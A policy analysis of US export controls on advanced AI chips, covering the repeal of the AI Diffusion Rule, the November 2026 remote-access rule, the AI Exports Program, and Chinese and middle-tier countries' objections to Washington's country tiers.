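Sellers to Chinese companies outside China had the opposite problem. Sales to those companies had required a licence since November 2023. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement from its own paragraph into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether the older one still applied. A seller could have argued that sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia no longer needed a licence.

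BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that non-enforcement applied only to buyers headquartered outside Macau and D:5 countries. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), from the law blog CM Trade Law, says the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created. BIS let legitimate data centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice. That concession suggests BIS knew some of those chips had arrived during the confusion, though it did not say how many.

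### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November (91 FR 74970), formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, though it deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

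BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, and with it the three tiers and the national quotas. It also removed several licence exceptions and the control on model weights.

BIS kept the manufacturing exception, as Morrison Foerster notes, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. The scope matters more for China, because a data centre in Thailand might buy Taiwanese-made chips from a distributor in Singapore. BIS can control how the data centre uses those chips only if it has jurisdiction over them in every country.

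BIS went back to the destination lists it had used before 2025, which cover the arms-embargoed countries and two other groups that raise national security or missile concerns. It then added five former Tier 2 countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

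The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the seller reports the transaction. If an American, a Japanese and a Malaysian company each built a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur, only the American company could receive H100s without a licence, even though Japan had been in Tier 1.

BIS also tightened its rules for chip factories. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data centre chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country subject to a licence requirement. It wanted more oversight of companies from these countries when they have their chips made elsewhere.

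### Renting more than 760 chips

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export controls did not cover cloud computing. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. The issue became prominent in 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

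Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This is a small cluster by the standards of AI training. Running at 40% of its peak speed, it would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the 2025 rule's controls on model weights began. The threshold therefore covers much more than training the most advanced models. A Chinese company could easily exceed it by training a mid-sized model or by running a finished one for many users, and BIS cites running advanced models as one of its concerns.

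The control continues after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and two years later starts renting 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen, the owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

To keep operators from staying below the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites, BIS counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator with ten unlinked sites could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each to the same Chinese company. The company would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run copies of a finished model at all ten. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how BIS adds sites together to be important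 subjects for industry comments.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to rank its products, but the data centre would need a licence before the retailer trained a language model on them. The same chips can do both jobs, so the operator would need a way to tell which one its customer was doing.

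BIS chose to review licence applications case by case, as it had for sales of H200-class chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chinese companies may therefore still be able to rent large clusters abroad, if American officials agree.

The rule may also cause disputes over whether earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions on this point "contestable", and companies that planned their projects around the 2009 opinion will presumably dispute those assertions.

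### How the two rules sort countries and companies

| | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries sorted | Every country, in three tiers | Embargoed countries, two older groups of concern and five added countries; no licence by destination for the rest |
| Test for countries | Partner list, arms embargo, or neither | Older lists, plus BIS's judgement of diversion risk |
| Test for companies | Headquarters of the company and its ultimate parent | The same test, with an exclusion for US companies in the five added countries |
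| Quota | 790 million TPP for a typical Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | No national quota; licence needed above 12 million TPP of computing supplied to D:5 or Macau companies |
| Companies with a Chinese parent | Licence needed for advanced chips in any country | Licence needed for advanced chips in any country, and now for large-scale renting |
| Closed model weights | Licence needed above 10²⁶ training operations | No control |

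The change is largest for ordinary buyers in countries that the United States does not consider risky. A German carmaker or an Indian bank can now buy 1,000 H100s without a licence, a certification or an annual limit. A company in Shanghai still needs a licence, and so does a cloud company in Frankfurt with a parent in Shenzhen. If the Frankfurt company instead rented the 1,000 chips from a German competitor, the competitor would now need a licence, which the 2025 rule did not require.

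The repeal therefore simplified the hierarchy without improving China's position in it. American politicians who wanted strict controls welcomed the result. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement is stronger than the regulation, because case-by-case review could still allow some access.

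Other countries can still lose their status. BIS plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the new rule, and the penalties it is considering include import restrictions, new licence requirements and "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". Eighteen months earlier, it had said it was abandoning the old rule partly because that rule downgraded partner countries. A government such as Malaysia's now risks a downgrade if it lets local data centres supply Chinese companies without the required licences.

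## Two American cases that both leave China outside

American supporters and opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule agreed that China should not get the best American chips, but disagreed about countries such as Poland, India and Malaysia. Supporters wanted to ration chips to these countries and attach conditions, while opponents wanted to sell them as many as they would buy and pursue smugglers.

### Chips in exchange for security

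The Biden administration reasoned that other countries wanted something only the United States and its allies could supply. When the White House announced the rule, it said the world's AI must run "on American rails". Two days later, Lennart Heim of RAND, a policy research organisation, and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained and largely defended the rule in a podcast interview, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). That July, Egan (2025) set out a wider strategy in *Global Compute and National Security*.

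Their case has four steps, and each needs a premise:

1. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced AI chips. This gives them power over buyers only if the buyers cannot get comparable chips elsewhere.
2. Washington can therefore demand security measures, and a break with Chinese suppliers, in return for chips. Buyers have to want the chips enough to agree, and BIS has to be able to tell whether they keep their word.
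3. Quotas, and limits on where companies may build, keep the largest clusters in the United States and Tier 1. This protects an American lead only if the best models go on needing the largest clusters.
4. Because the rule covers every country, smugglers and Chinese companies that rent chips cannot escape it by moving next door. For this to work, BIS has to enforce the rule in far more places than it had policed before.

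Heim had good evidence for the first premise in January 2025. He estimated that Huawei's best available chip was at least four years behind Nvidia's and had weaker software. He checked a database of about 800 AI models, about 250 of which had known hardware, and found two trained on Huawei chips. A colleague searched worldwide for data centres using Chinese chips and found few. Heim recommended repeating the check every six months or every year, since the balance could change.

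The main evidence for the second premise is the G42 deal, in which the Emirati company gave up its Chinese holdings and equipment to get chips. The research firm Rhodium Group argues in *Silent Saboteurs* that the rule would have given BIS the same kind of leverage over data centre companies everywhere. Heim and Egan also liked that BIS had published the conditions. Before the rule, officials could attach any condition to a licence in private, so other buyers could not know what Washington would ask of them.

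But the G42 deal also shows how hard it is to know what a concession is worth. According to Egan, G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to another fund controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, G42's chairman, which would mean he kept the ties to China that the company gave up.

The third premise weakens over time. Egan cites research finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, so a country with an eighth of the chips would be two years behind in reaching any particular ability. Supporters reply that the leaders benefit from the same efficiency gains and can use their extra chips to build more capable models. That is a good reply if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but a weaker one if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from spreading,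 because limits on chips would only delay the spread.

Even the rule's defenders worried about enforcement. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, nearly three times a typical Tier 2 country's three-year quota. Journalists uncovered one shipment worth almost twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $57 million. Supporters saw the smuggling as a reason for worldwide coverage. The AI developer Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, told the government in April 2025 that delaying the rule would give China an opportunity to smuggle chips through third countries. But judging by the same figures, BIS seemed to be struggling with the countries it already covered, and Egan said in January that expanding its job made no sense without new money, staff or technology.

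Another gap Heim pointed out was that the rule's security conditions did not apply to data centres in the United States, where developers train most of the leading models. Export law let BIS require guards and windowless server rooms in Malaysia but not in Virginia.

### Selling widely and policing narrowly

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) makes the opposing case. It argues that foreign sales pay for the research behind the next generation of American chips, so limiting sales to about 150 countries would weaken the industry that gives the United States its lead. Rather than accept a future as "computing backwaters", those countries would invest in suppliers beyond the reach of American law and build closer ties with China. The chips also have many uses outside AI, such as analysing large data sets, so rationing them would slow work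 in other fields too.

Brookings overstates how tight the rationing was. The 25% and 7% limits applied to the computing power that approved American companies owned themselves, but Brookings treats them as limits on what those companies could sell to Tier 2 customers. Nvidia could still have sold chips to an Indian bank under the small-order exception, or to an approved Indian cloud company.

Brookings's complaint about competition is stronger. It expected a few approved companies to form a cartel and lobby for rules that kept newcomers out. Heim, who supported the rule, conceded that smaller cloud providers would find the security requirements harder to meet than Microsoft or Amazon would. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said he was confident his company could comply.

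Companies with sales at stake made the case more loudly. Nvidia spoke out against the rule, as the risk analysis firm Kharon reported. In *America Last?*, Oracle executive Ken Glueck (2025) insisted that the technology industry and Washington's China hawks shared the goal of beating China in AI, chips and cloud computing, which he called the defining economic and security issue of the time. Oracle objected that the rule would help Chinese companies win customers. Oracle also planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have broken the 7% limit.

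The Trump administration adopted the case for wide sales and combined it with tighter controls on China. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) summarises the administration's AI Action Plan as supporting exports of complete AI systems to allies, stronger enforcement of chip controls, and wider controls on chipmaking equipment.

This approach assumes that BIS can find the places where diversion happens and deal with them one at a time. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) doubted this. The Biden administration had restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly over fears of diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie expected new controls there to move the smuggling again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America, leaving officials to play "whack-a-mole".

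BIS's November 2026 licence requirements for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil partly support that prediction, but they show only that BIS saw a risk in those countries, not that smugglers had moved there. Opponents of the tiers can also answer that restricting five more countries is a much smaller imposition than restricting about 150.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025. It is the clearest example of the second approach in practice. A Commerce Department notice in the Federal Register that October explains the design. Groups of companies, called consortia, propose a "full-stack" package for a particular country or region. The package has to contain:

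- chips and servers, with storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures for the models
- applications for a specific use, such as health care or farming

The consortium must also explain who will build, own and run the data centres, and what help it wants from the government. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments. Federal agencies can then support those it chooses with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance.

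Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Kenyan company that wanted a large data centre would have applied to BIS and shown that it met American conditions. Under the exports programme, an American consortium could approach the Kenyan government with a finished plan and a federal loan guarantee. In both cases Washington would want Kenya to rely on American technology. The executive order aims to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries, and the Commerce Department's notice invited public comment on how the programme could help do this.

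Every proposal under the programme must still comply with export controls. The department also asked whether it should create a "trusted partner" scheme for foreign countries and companies. Depending on the criteria, it could sort countries again, though by rewarding those at the top rather than setting quotas for the rest.

By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications to take part, three times what it had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Officials warned they were short of staff. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the department picked 33 consortia, which will get priority in export reviews. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence".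 The department is also setting up a national gateway for such exports, described in the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The State Department has a separate programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

The application figures show that American companies want federal support, but not how many foreign governments will buy the packages or whether those governments would otherwise have bought Chinese ones. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The loans and guarantees would then help American companies without giving Washington any more influence.

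The administration still used worldwide controls when it thought it needed them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a later government letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The requirement covered British and Chinese companies alike, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted most companies based in Britain.

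### How the middle tier reacted

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. This division was awkward for a single market, because the headquarters test would have applied Poland's restrictions to Polish companies operating in Germany. Egan records that the European Commission argued that selling AI chips to the EU was "an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk".

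Poland's deputy prime minister called his country's exclusion from the top tier "incomprehensible", said it had no substantive basis, and urged EU officials to push back. Israel convened an emergency panel, and a senior Israeli researcher called for a clear national AI strategy. India signalled that it would raise objections with Washington, and Indian experts warned that the cap on chips could hold back innovation and increase costs.

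Supporters could answer that BIS had chosen Tier 1 partly by how well governments prevented diversion. EU members share a common regulation on exporting sensitive goods, but national authorities enforce it, so BIS could have had reasons to trust Germany's controls more than Poland's. But BIS published no country-by-country assessment, so the Polish government could not tell what it had done wrong, and the rule gave it no way to earn a place in Tier 1. Heim thought this too rigid and wanted BIS to tell countries how they could join Tier 1.

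The Carnegie Endowment proposed keeping the tiers but making them much less insulting to countries outside the top group. It would have moved the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland into that group, told everyone else that promotion was negotiable, and given India a larger quota. It also wanted to drop the 7% limit, which it thought added little security beyond the 25% limit and the other conditions. But it would have tightened the small-order exception from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and use the full allowance for each.

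Another answer to the complaints was that the quotas would hardly have affected most countries. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below the licence-free limit. Heim observed that few governments had ever planned to build a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, disputed this in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. He thought Malaysia would be hit hardest, followed by India. Malaysia's data centre capacity was due to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, which would have made it the world's third-largest data centre country. In India, the conglomerate Reliance was planning a single 3-gigawatt campus. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that is enough electricity for about two million H100s, or about 40 times India's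 quota for ordinary licences and more than six times the ceiling for an approved company.

Harithas calculated that the same quota covered only about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s, both newer Nvidia chips. A Tier 2 country would have fallen further behind the leaders each year, though it would not have been worse off in absolute terms.

Harithas thought the rule would cause resentment even in countries with no such plans. He wrote that telling a country it was never going to win is different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". Egan made a similar point in January when she disagreed with Heim's focus on the numbers. She argued that governments often use their control of a supply chain to get their way, but usually in private.

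The figures for Malaysia, the country that stood to lose most from the rule, also support the other side, though. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, nearly a fifth of the country's projected capacity. A policy of selling freely to Malaysia would eventually have had to deal with such leasing, and the November 2026 rule on renting chips is an attempt to do so.

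### Chinese chips or American deals?

Brookings predicted that rationing would drive Tier 2 countries towards China. Nobody can know whether it was right, because the government gave up enforcing the rule before most of its requirements applied. Tier 2 governments expected rationing for four months but never experienced it.

The most visible deals that spring were the AI partnerships the Trump administration announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, the same week BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. According to Egan, the Emirates would reportedly get 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. G42 had to build an equivalent facility in the United States for every one it built at home. In Saudi Arabia, the new state-backed company Humain agreed deals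 with Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer.

These numbers are far above what the rule would have allowed. G42's share alone would be 300,000 chips over three years. If all were B200s, they would equal about 680,000 H100s by Harithas's conversion, more than twice the rule's 2027 ceiling for an approved national company.

Opponents of the rule can cite the Gulf deals as evidence that the Gulf states chose American technology when Washington offered generous access, while supporters can say that the Emirates accepted conditions because it had no alternative to American technology, which was their first premise. The agreement's value for security is hard to judge from outside. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it contained strong guarantees against diversion, but the details were not public when Egan wrote. She suggested using the abandoned rule's security requirements as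 a baseline.

Neither reading helps much in predicting what the Gulf states would do if they could choose between American and Chinese chips. In July 2025, Egan thought it implausible that Chinese suppliers could meet the Gulf states' needs, since China could not meet its own demand for advanced chips, but she expected China to export aggressively as soon as it could. The fact that the Gulf states did not turn to Chinese chips in 2025 therefore shows that China had few to sell, and their behavior could change as Chinese output grows.

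Harithas thought a group of Tier 2 countries might take a "Third Way" rather than turn to China, building modest AI systems of their own that were good enough to make them less dependent on either the United States or China. There are signs of this. Brazil has let Huawei supply its 5G networks, has courted both American and Chinese investment in AI, and plans to develop its own AI processors. Saudi Arabia uses Huawei as its main 5G supplier while American companies build data centres there.

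But some governments were already investing in their own AI before the rule. Brazil announced its AI investment plan in July 2024, six months before BIS published the rule, and India had already launched its national AI programme. The Dutch parliament has voted for a national cloud to reduce dependence on American companies, even though the rule placed the Netherlands in Tier 1, the least restricted group. Egan believes American restrictions have sped up such efforts, which is plausible, but a government may want its own computing even if the rule favours its country.

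A country can also come to depend on Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips. Harithas worried that developers short of computing power would build on open-weight models from Chinese companies, and that China would become the leader of open AI development by default. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Wider sales of American chips would not prevent this dependence either, since Nvidia chips can run Chinese models.

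Harithas thought the Trump administration would probably keep the rule and expand it, because it suited an "America First" policy and would be useful in negotiations. Instead, the administration preferred to negotiate without it. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that this would be hard to do with many countries at once, since four departments can each object to a licence. The two Gulf deals show that Washington can negotiate quickly with rich governments it cares about, but not that it could do so with 150 governments.

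### China's place in both cases

The dispute was about how to treat Tier 2. Neither side proposed giving China a share in making the rules.

None of the proposals to keep some form of tiers gave China a way to move up. Carnegie proposed a way for countries in the middle group to join the top one. CSIS suggested a new "Tier 2A" for middle-tier countries with large AI investments. In January 2025, Egan expected countries to move between Tiers 1 and 2 as they reached agreements with Washington, but little movement out of Tier 3.

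Those who wanted wider sales saw China mainly as a competitor to beat, and sometimes as a customer. When the administration allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese buyers, it wanted a quarter of the revenue. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the policy appeared to depend on a 25% tariff charged when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. Chinese companies could get chips this way, but Washington chose the chips and the buyers and set the price.

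Egan came closest to giving China a role. She wrote that effective global standards "should eventually include, rather than exclude, China", because an accident in a foreign laboratory can harm Americans. But she wanted the United States and its partners to settle the standards first, in bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, to which China does not belong, and in wider ones such as the G20. She argued that the United States could "write the rulebook that others will follow" by proposing guidelines on data centre security and the chip supply chain, and those others would include China.

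## China's case against a hierarchy designed in Washington

Chinese officials objected to the AI Diffusion Rule on the day BIS announced it, and have objected to later American chip controls in much the same words. Their statements combine three complaints: that the United States has no authority to sort other countries, that it sorts them by political closeness instead of conduct, and that it denies China's right to technology for peaceful purposes. A new regime could resolve one of these complaints without resolving the others. A treaty that kept China in the bottom tier would address authority but not access, while generous American licences would address access but not authority.

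### Who may sort countries

On 13 January 2025 China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of expanding its "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying domestic law to people and goods abroad. The ministry also complained that the rule obstructed other countries' normal trade with China, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). For example, a Malaysian cloud company could not have become a validated end user without ending its reliance on Huawei's AI chips, a condition that neither Malaysia nor China had agreed to.

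The ministry called the US rule a blatant violation of multilateral trade rules but did not say which ones. World Trade Organization agreements let members restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and governments disagree about how much freedom each has to define those interests. China could therefore have trouble winning the legal argument, but its political objection does not depend on the law.

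The ministry took much of the rest of its case from American companies, which had complained that the Biden administration was acting hastily and regulating too much. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, quoted Nvidia and the Oracle executive Ken Glueck at length. But the companies wanted to sell more chips and Glueck wanted the United States to beat China, and none of them disputed Washington's right to decide who could buy the chips.

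China's position did not soften after the repeal of the tiers. BIS announced its new rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and China's Foreign and Commerce ministries condemned it the next day. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun again complained of long-arm jurisdiction and of interference in trade between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry mentioned the repeal in these remarks, which is understandable because BIS had kept its worldwide jurisdiction over chips and added licence requirements for five countries that trade heavily with China.

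By November, the ministries were also accusing the United States of departing from a consensus reached by the two countries' leaders. This complaint was specific to China, unlike the older objections to US overreach towards other countries. In June, after BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences, the Commerce Ministry had raised only the older objections, according to Huang and Xie (2026), in *商务部回应美所谓封堵芯片“监管漏洞”等热点问题*.

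### Closeness or conduct

Guo had made the complaint about tiers most directly the day after BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he accused the United States of splitting the world into tiers and giving access only to "close" countries. He said its real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own scientific progress, and warned against making AI "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy".

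He was partly right about how BIS chose Tier 1. One of its two criteria, preventing diversion, concerns a country's conduct, while the other, serving interests shared with the United States and its allies, is close to a test of alignment. But closeness to the United States cannot explain why Poland and Israel were in Tier 2. Wealth alone cannot explain the division either, because all 18 partners in Tier 1 were rich, but so were Switzerland and Singapore, which were in Tier 2.

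The complaint is much stronger about China's own place in the hierarchy. BIS put China in Tier 3 because it was on the list of arms-embargoed countries, where it had been placed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. BIS did have evidence of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. But the legal test rested on a 35-year-old decision that had nothing to do with chips, and a Chinese company with a perfect compliance record would have faced the same presumption of denial as a smuggler. BIS kept that test in its November 2026 rule on renting chips, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes.

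### The resolutions on peaceful uses

China has used the UN General Assembly to press its claim to a right of access. Since 2021 it has sponsored four resolutions there on "promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". In *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), China's Foreign Ministry described their aim as advancing nonproliferation and peaceful uses together.

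The right comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entitles its members to the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful nuclear energy. In *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), the UN General Assembly repeated those words but extended the right from the treaty's members to all states, and from nuclear energy to peaceful purposes in general. That is broad enough to include AI chips, although the Assembly did not mention AI.

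The Assembly also noted with concern the "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and attempts to impose such restrictions through nonproliferation arrangements. It urged states not to keep restrictions incompatible with their obligations. The resolution has limited force against US chip controls, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and no treaty obliges Washington to sell China AI chips.

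The text also limits the right, which states should not abuse "for proliferation purposes". Treaties define what states may not do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but no treaty does this for AI. China and the United States can therefore both accept the limit and still disagree about any given shipment. For example, a data centre for commercial AI could be a peaceful use in China's view and a source of military computing power in the United States' view.

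In December 2021, the UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Supporters made up slightly less than half of the 163 states that took part, and about 30 other member states did not take part.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists 27 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The Diffusion Rule later put none of them in Tier 1 and at least ten in Tier 3. Many therefore had their own reasons to oppose American export controls. Others, such as Kiribati and Gambia, were poor countries with no prospect of building a large AI cluster, and presumably cared more about the principle than the chips.

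The Assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (Wan and Cao, 2026) reports, without giving figures, that Guo welcomed the large vote in favour. He took it as a rejection of export-control abuse and of a technological "iron curtain". That reads a good deal into the vote, since a government can support a general right to peaceful technology without taking China's side on advanced chips.

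China has reached agreement more easily when it leaves out export controls. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus another Chinese-sponsored resolution, on helping countries build their ability to use AI.

### Sorting AI systems instead of countries

China has also proposed its own principles for governing AI. It announced them one day after the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, according to International Business Times. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and calls for equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever a country's size or social system. It also favors decisions by consensus and supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

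In the same document, the ministry proposed a different kind of tiering, in which AI systems would be tested, assigned risk levels and managed according to those levels. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would face the same restrictions whether a laboratory in Beijing or San Francisco had trained it. Because a system's tier would depend on what it could do, this scheme would answer the complaint that Washington sorts countries by how close they are to the United States.

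But the ministry did not propose who would set the levels, what tests they would use, or what a developer would have to do at the highest level. It also wanted to make AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms while keeping terrorists from misusing them. These aims conflict if a published model turns out to be dangerous, since nobody can recall its weights. Consensus would give China the equal say it lacked under the AI Diffusion Rule, but any government could then block a restriction on its own companies.

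In July 2025 China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. The proposal is a more concrete alternative to American leadership than the 2023 principles, but other governments might worry about Chinese influence over the organization, much as China worries about rules written in Washington.

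### What China accepts for nuclear weapons

China's nuclear policy shows that it accepts some tiering of countries. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office reaffirmed support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which privileges China as a recognized nuclear-weapon state. China also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states.

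Since 2016 China has opposed India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China thus condemns exclusive groups while helping to keep a large developing country out of one. It can reply that its condition comes from a treaty that almost every state has joined, and that any applicant could meet it. India would have to give up its nuclear weapons, but it at least knows what the condition is, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule gave China no comparable condition to meet.

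China has demanded stricter treatment of American allies too. The State Council Information Office objected to the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines because the plan would transfer weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons. It wanted members of the International Atomic Energy Agency to settle the inspection arrangements by consensus, which would give China a veto.

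In the same white paper, the office accused "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". It wants universal nonproliferation rules negotiated by many countries, and it holds that rules written by blocs cannot replace them. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that the 2025 white paper goes beyond those of 1995 and 2005, which dealt with weapons and armed forces, by including a full chapter on emerging fields, including AI.

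China also accepts that stronger states can have heavier duties. It argues that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals must disarm first and that others should join the negotiations later. The same principle applied to AI would limit the United States first, because it has the most computing power. This would serve China's interests while it is behind, but less so if it catches up.

### China's own export controls

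The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is harder to reconcile with China's own recent export controls. On 3 December 2024, six weeks before BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, China's Commerce Ministry declared that it would in principle refuse to license exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. This put the United States in the equivalent of the rule's denial tier for these metals, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. The ministry also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed Chinese supplies on to American buyers.

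In October 2025 the ministry extended its export controls to certain goods made abroad. These goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates, made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if the manufacturer had used Chinese rare-earth technology. A Korean company selling such goods to a German one would have had to apply to Beijing. The rule works much like the American foreign direct product rule. It also called for case-by-case review of exports connected with the most advanced chips or with AI with potential military uses.

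China suspended both measures in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States. Its officials had described the rare-earth rule as a lawful control and not a ban, and had promised licences for civilian uses. American officials tend to describe their own controls the same way.

China may object to long-arm jurisdiction only when it is the target, or it may dislike the practice but copy it in self-defence. The timing gives the second explanation some support, since China's ban on metals came one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. Either way, China has shown it is willing to sort foreign buyers without their consent.

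China's ordinary export controls also resemble those of the US. According to China's State Council Information Office, China requires foreign governments that buy its weapons to certify who will use them and promise not to pass them on without its consent. BIS asked for a similar promise from Tier 1 companies buying chips. New Chinese regulations and a control list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, took effect in December 2024. China therefore already has much of the legal framework it would need to restrict AI chip exports.

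### Limits on AI and fears of containment

Some Chinese scientists have argued for firm limits on dangerous AI. In March 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, met Western researchers in Beijing and joined them in calling for "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These included a system copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

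Arms-control specialists have begun to treat AI as part of their field. *White Paper on Arms Control in New Era Demonstrates Responsibility of China* (Guo Xiaobing, 2025) lists AI with outer space and cyberspace as areas where China has a position on security governance.

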